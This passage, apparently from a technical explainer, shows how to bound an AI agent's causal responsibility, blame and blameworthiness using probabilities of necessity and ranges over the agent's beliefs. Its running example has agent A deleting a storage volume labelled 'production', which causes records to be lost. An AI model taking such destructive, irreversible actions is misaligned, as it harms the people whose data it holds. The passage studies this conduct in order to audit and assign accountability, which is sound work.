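| Never catches a cold | 70 | 50 |
| Colds if Joe sprays | 30 | 30 |
| Colds if Joe doesn't spray | 20 | 20 |
| Share of colds after spraying that Joe caused | 1/3 | 1 |

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call the last row the probability of necessity, or PN. It is the probability that the outcome would not have happened without the action, given that both happened. Let r₁ be the risk with the action and r₀ the risk without it. If exposure is random, or as good as random, then

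max(0, r₁ − r₀)/r₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(r₁, 1 − r₀)/r₁.

For Joe, the limits are 0.1/0.3 = 1/3 and 0.3/0.3 = 1. Tian and Pearl show that no narrower limits are possible without more assumptions, so studying more neighbours wouldn't narrow the range. If we assume that spraying never prevents a cold, the range shrinks to its lower limit, 1/3.

Courts have often held a defendant responsible only if exposure more than doubled the risk, which guarantees that the probability of necessity (PN) is above 1/2. Joe multiplied the risk by only 1.5, so he would not be held responsible under this rule, although his true PN could be as high as 1.

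The formula doesn't apply directly to an agent that chooses when to act, but combining the agent's ordinary record with an experiment can give useful limits on PN. Suppose A deletes a volume in 50 of 100 jobs, and the company loses records in 15 of those 50. It also loses records in 5 of the 50 jobs where A holds back. Engineers then run 100 equivalent jobs with A forced to hold back, and 8 lose records. We can expect 5 of those losses in jobs where A would have held back anyway, which leaves 3 in jobs where it would have deleted the volume. So at most 3 of the original 15 losses would have happened without the deletion, and PN is at least 12/15, or 0.8.

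*Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) explains that engineers may be able to narrow the limits further if they know part of the causal structure. But PN measures only but-for causation. If B also deleted the volume, A's PN is 0, but A's degree of responsibility is still 1/2.

### A range for the agent's beliefs

Suppose the evidence puts q, the probability A gave to the volume being live, between 0.1 and 0.6, and p between 0.3 and 0.7. A's degree of blame is q(1 − p/2), and its degree of blameworthiness is q(1 − p) if holding back costs nothing extra. Both rise with q and fall with p, so they are lowest at q = 0.1 and p = 0.7 and highest at q = 0.6 and p = 0.3.

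| What is uncertain | Degree of blame | Degree of blameworthiness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both q and p | 0.065 to 0.51 | 0.03 to 0.42 |
| Only q, with p = 0.5 | 0.075 to 0.45 | 0.05 to 0.30 |
| Only p, with q = 0.2 | 0.13 to 0.17 | 0.06 to 0.14 |

Most of the uncertainty comes from q. If A may never have thought about B, p could also be 0, and the upper bound of both ranges rises to 0.6.

These ranges allow every combination of q and p, so they may be too wide. Suppose A's other choices show that it deletes a volume only when it believes the chance that its deletion will make the difference is at most 0.1. Then q(1 − p) can't exceed 0.1, which rules out the beliefs that gave the highest grades. The top of the range falls from 0.42 to 0.1 for blameworthiness and from 0.51 to about 0.22 for blame.

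### Averaging over hypotheses about the agent

An investigator may be able to estimate how likely each hypothesis about A's beliefs is. We could then grade A under each hypothesis and average the grades, or average the beliefs first and calculate one grade. For the degree of blame, both methods give the same answer.

To prove this, let Pr₁, Pr₂ and so on be the possible probability distributions over causal settings, and let w₁, w₂ and so on be the investigator's probabilities for them. If a hypothesis leaves out a setting, we give that setting probability 0. The average grade is

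Σᵢ wᵢ Σ dr(M, u) Prᵢ(M, u) = Σ dr(M, u) [Σᵢ wᵢ Prᵢ(M, u)],

where dr(M, u) is the degree of responsibility the action would have in setting (M, u), and the sums without an index run over all the settings. We can change the order of the sums because dr doesn't depend on what A believed. The expression in square brackets is the average belief, so the right-hand side is the degree of blame at that belief. In other words, the degree of blame is linear in the agent's joint probabilities.

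We have to average the joint probabilities of the four cases, because averaging q and p separately can give the wrong degree of blame. Suppose A's beliefs were equally likely to be q = 0.1 and p = 0.7, or q = 0.6 and p = 0.3. The two degrees of blame are 0.065 and 0.51, which average 0.2875. Averaging q and p separately gives 0.35 and 0.5, and a degree of blame of 0.2625. Averaging the joint probabilities gives 0.125 for the case where the volume is live and B deletes it, and 0.225 for the case where it is live and B holds back. The degree of blame is then 0.125/2 + 0.225 = 0.2875, which matches the average of the two degrees of blame.

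#### Where averaging beliefs goes wrong

The degree of blameworthiness replaces any fall in risk with 0, so averaging an agent's possible beliefs before grading can make the grade too low. Suppose A installed a software patch, and an investigator thinks it equally likely that A expected the patch to raise the risk of a loss by 0.4 or to lower it by 0.4. With equal costs, A's grade is 0.4 under the first hypothesis and 0 under the second, for an average of 0.2. If the investigator averages the beliefs first, the expected change in risk is 0, so the grade is 0.

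When costs are equal, blameworthiness is convex, so the average grade is never lower than the grade at the average belief. This also holds when A had several alternatives, because the maximum of several convex functions is also convex. The two methods agree in the deletion example because A had only one alternative and deleting the volume doesn't reduce the risk under any hypothesis.

Uncertain costs can reverse the inequality. Let N, the constant that limits how far costs excuse an agent, be 10. Under one hypothesis, A thought its action raised the risk by 0.4 and that the alternative would cost 8 units more, so its grade is 0.08. Under the other, A expected no change in risk and no extra cost, so its grade is 0. The average grade is 0.04, but grading the average belief, a rise of 0.2 and an extra cost of 4, gives 0.12.

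The safe procedure is to calculate the grade under each hypothesis about the agent's beliefs before averaging. An agent that was undecided between the two views of the patch expected no change on balance, so its grade should be 0. But if A held one of the two views and we don't know which, averaging them gives a belief that A didn't hold under either hypothesis. Beckers's rule needs the same care, because its grade can jump when two probabilities are almost equal.

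### What to report

A report on agent A should give a range for each grade, identify the assumptions that affect it most, and separate A's actual beliefs from those it should have had. In the table's standard beliefs, q is 0.9 because of the "production" label, and p ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 because reviewers may disagree about whether A should have relied on B to notice it.

| | Actual beliefs | Standard beliefs |
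| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability that the volume is live | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Probability that B deletes it | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Degree of blame | 0.065 to 0.51 | 0.675 to 0.855 |
| Degree of blameworthiness | 0.03 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.81 |
| What moves the grades most | What A thought about the volume | Whether A should have relied on B to notice the label |

Combining the columns into one range, from 0.065 to 0.855 for blame, would mix two kinds of disagreement. More evidence about A can narrow the range in the first column, but the second depends partly on what we should expect of an agent like A, which can't be determined from logs.

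The report should give the degree of responsibility on a separate line, as a range from 1/2 to 1 if B's log is missing. It should also state the causal model, the test of causation, the alternatives and N. If it gives an average, it should state whose probabilities were used. Without such probabilities, the middle of a range is no more likely than any other point.

A breakdown like this also shows what to investigate next. If the investigator offers bets to copies of A and finds that q is between 0.15 and 0.25, the range for blame on A's actual beliefs shrinks from 0.065–0.51 to about 0.10–0.21. Learning that p was exactly 0.5 would narrow it only to 0.075–0.45, so the investigator should use the remaining time to find out what A thought about the volume.
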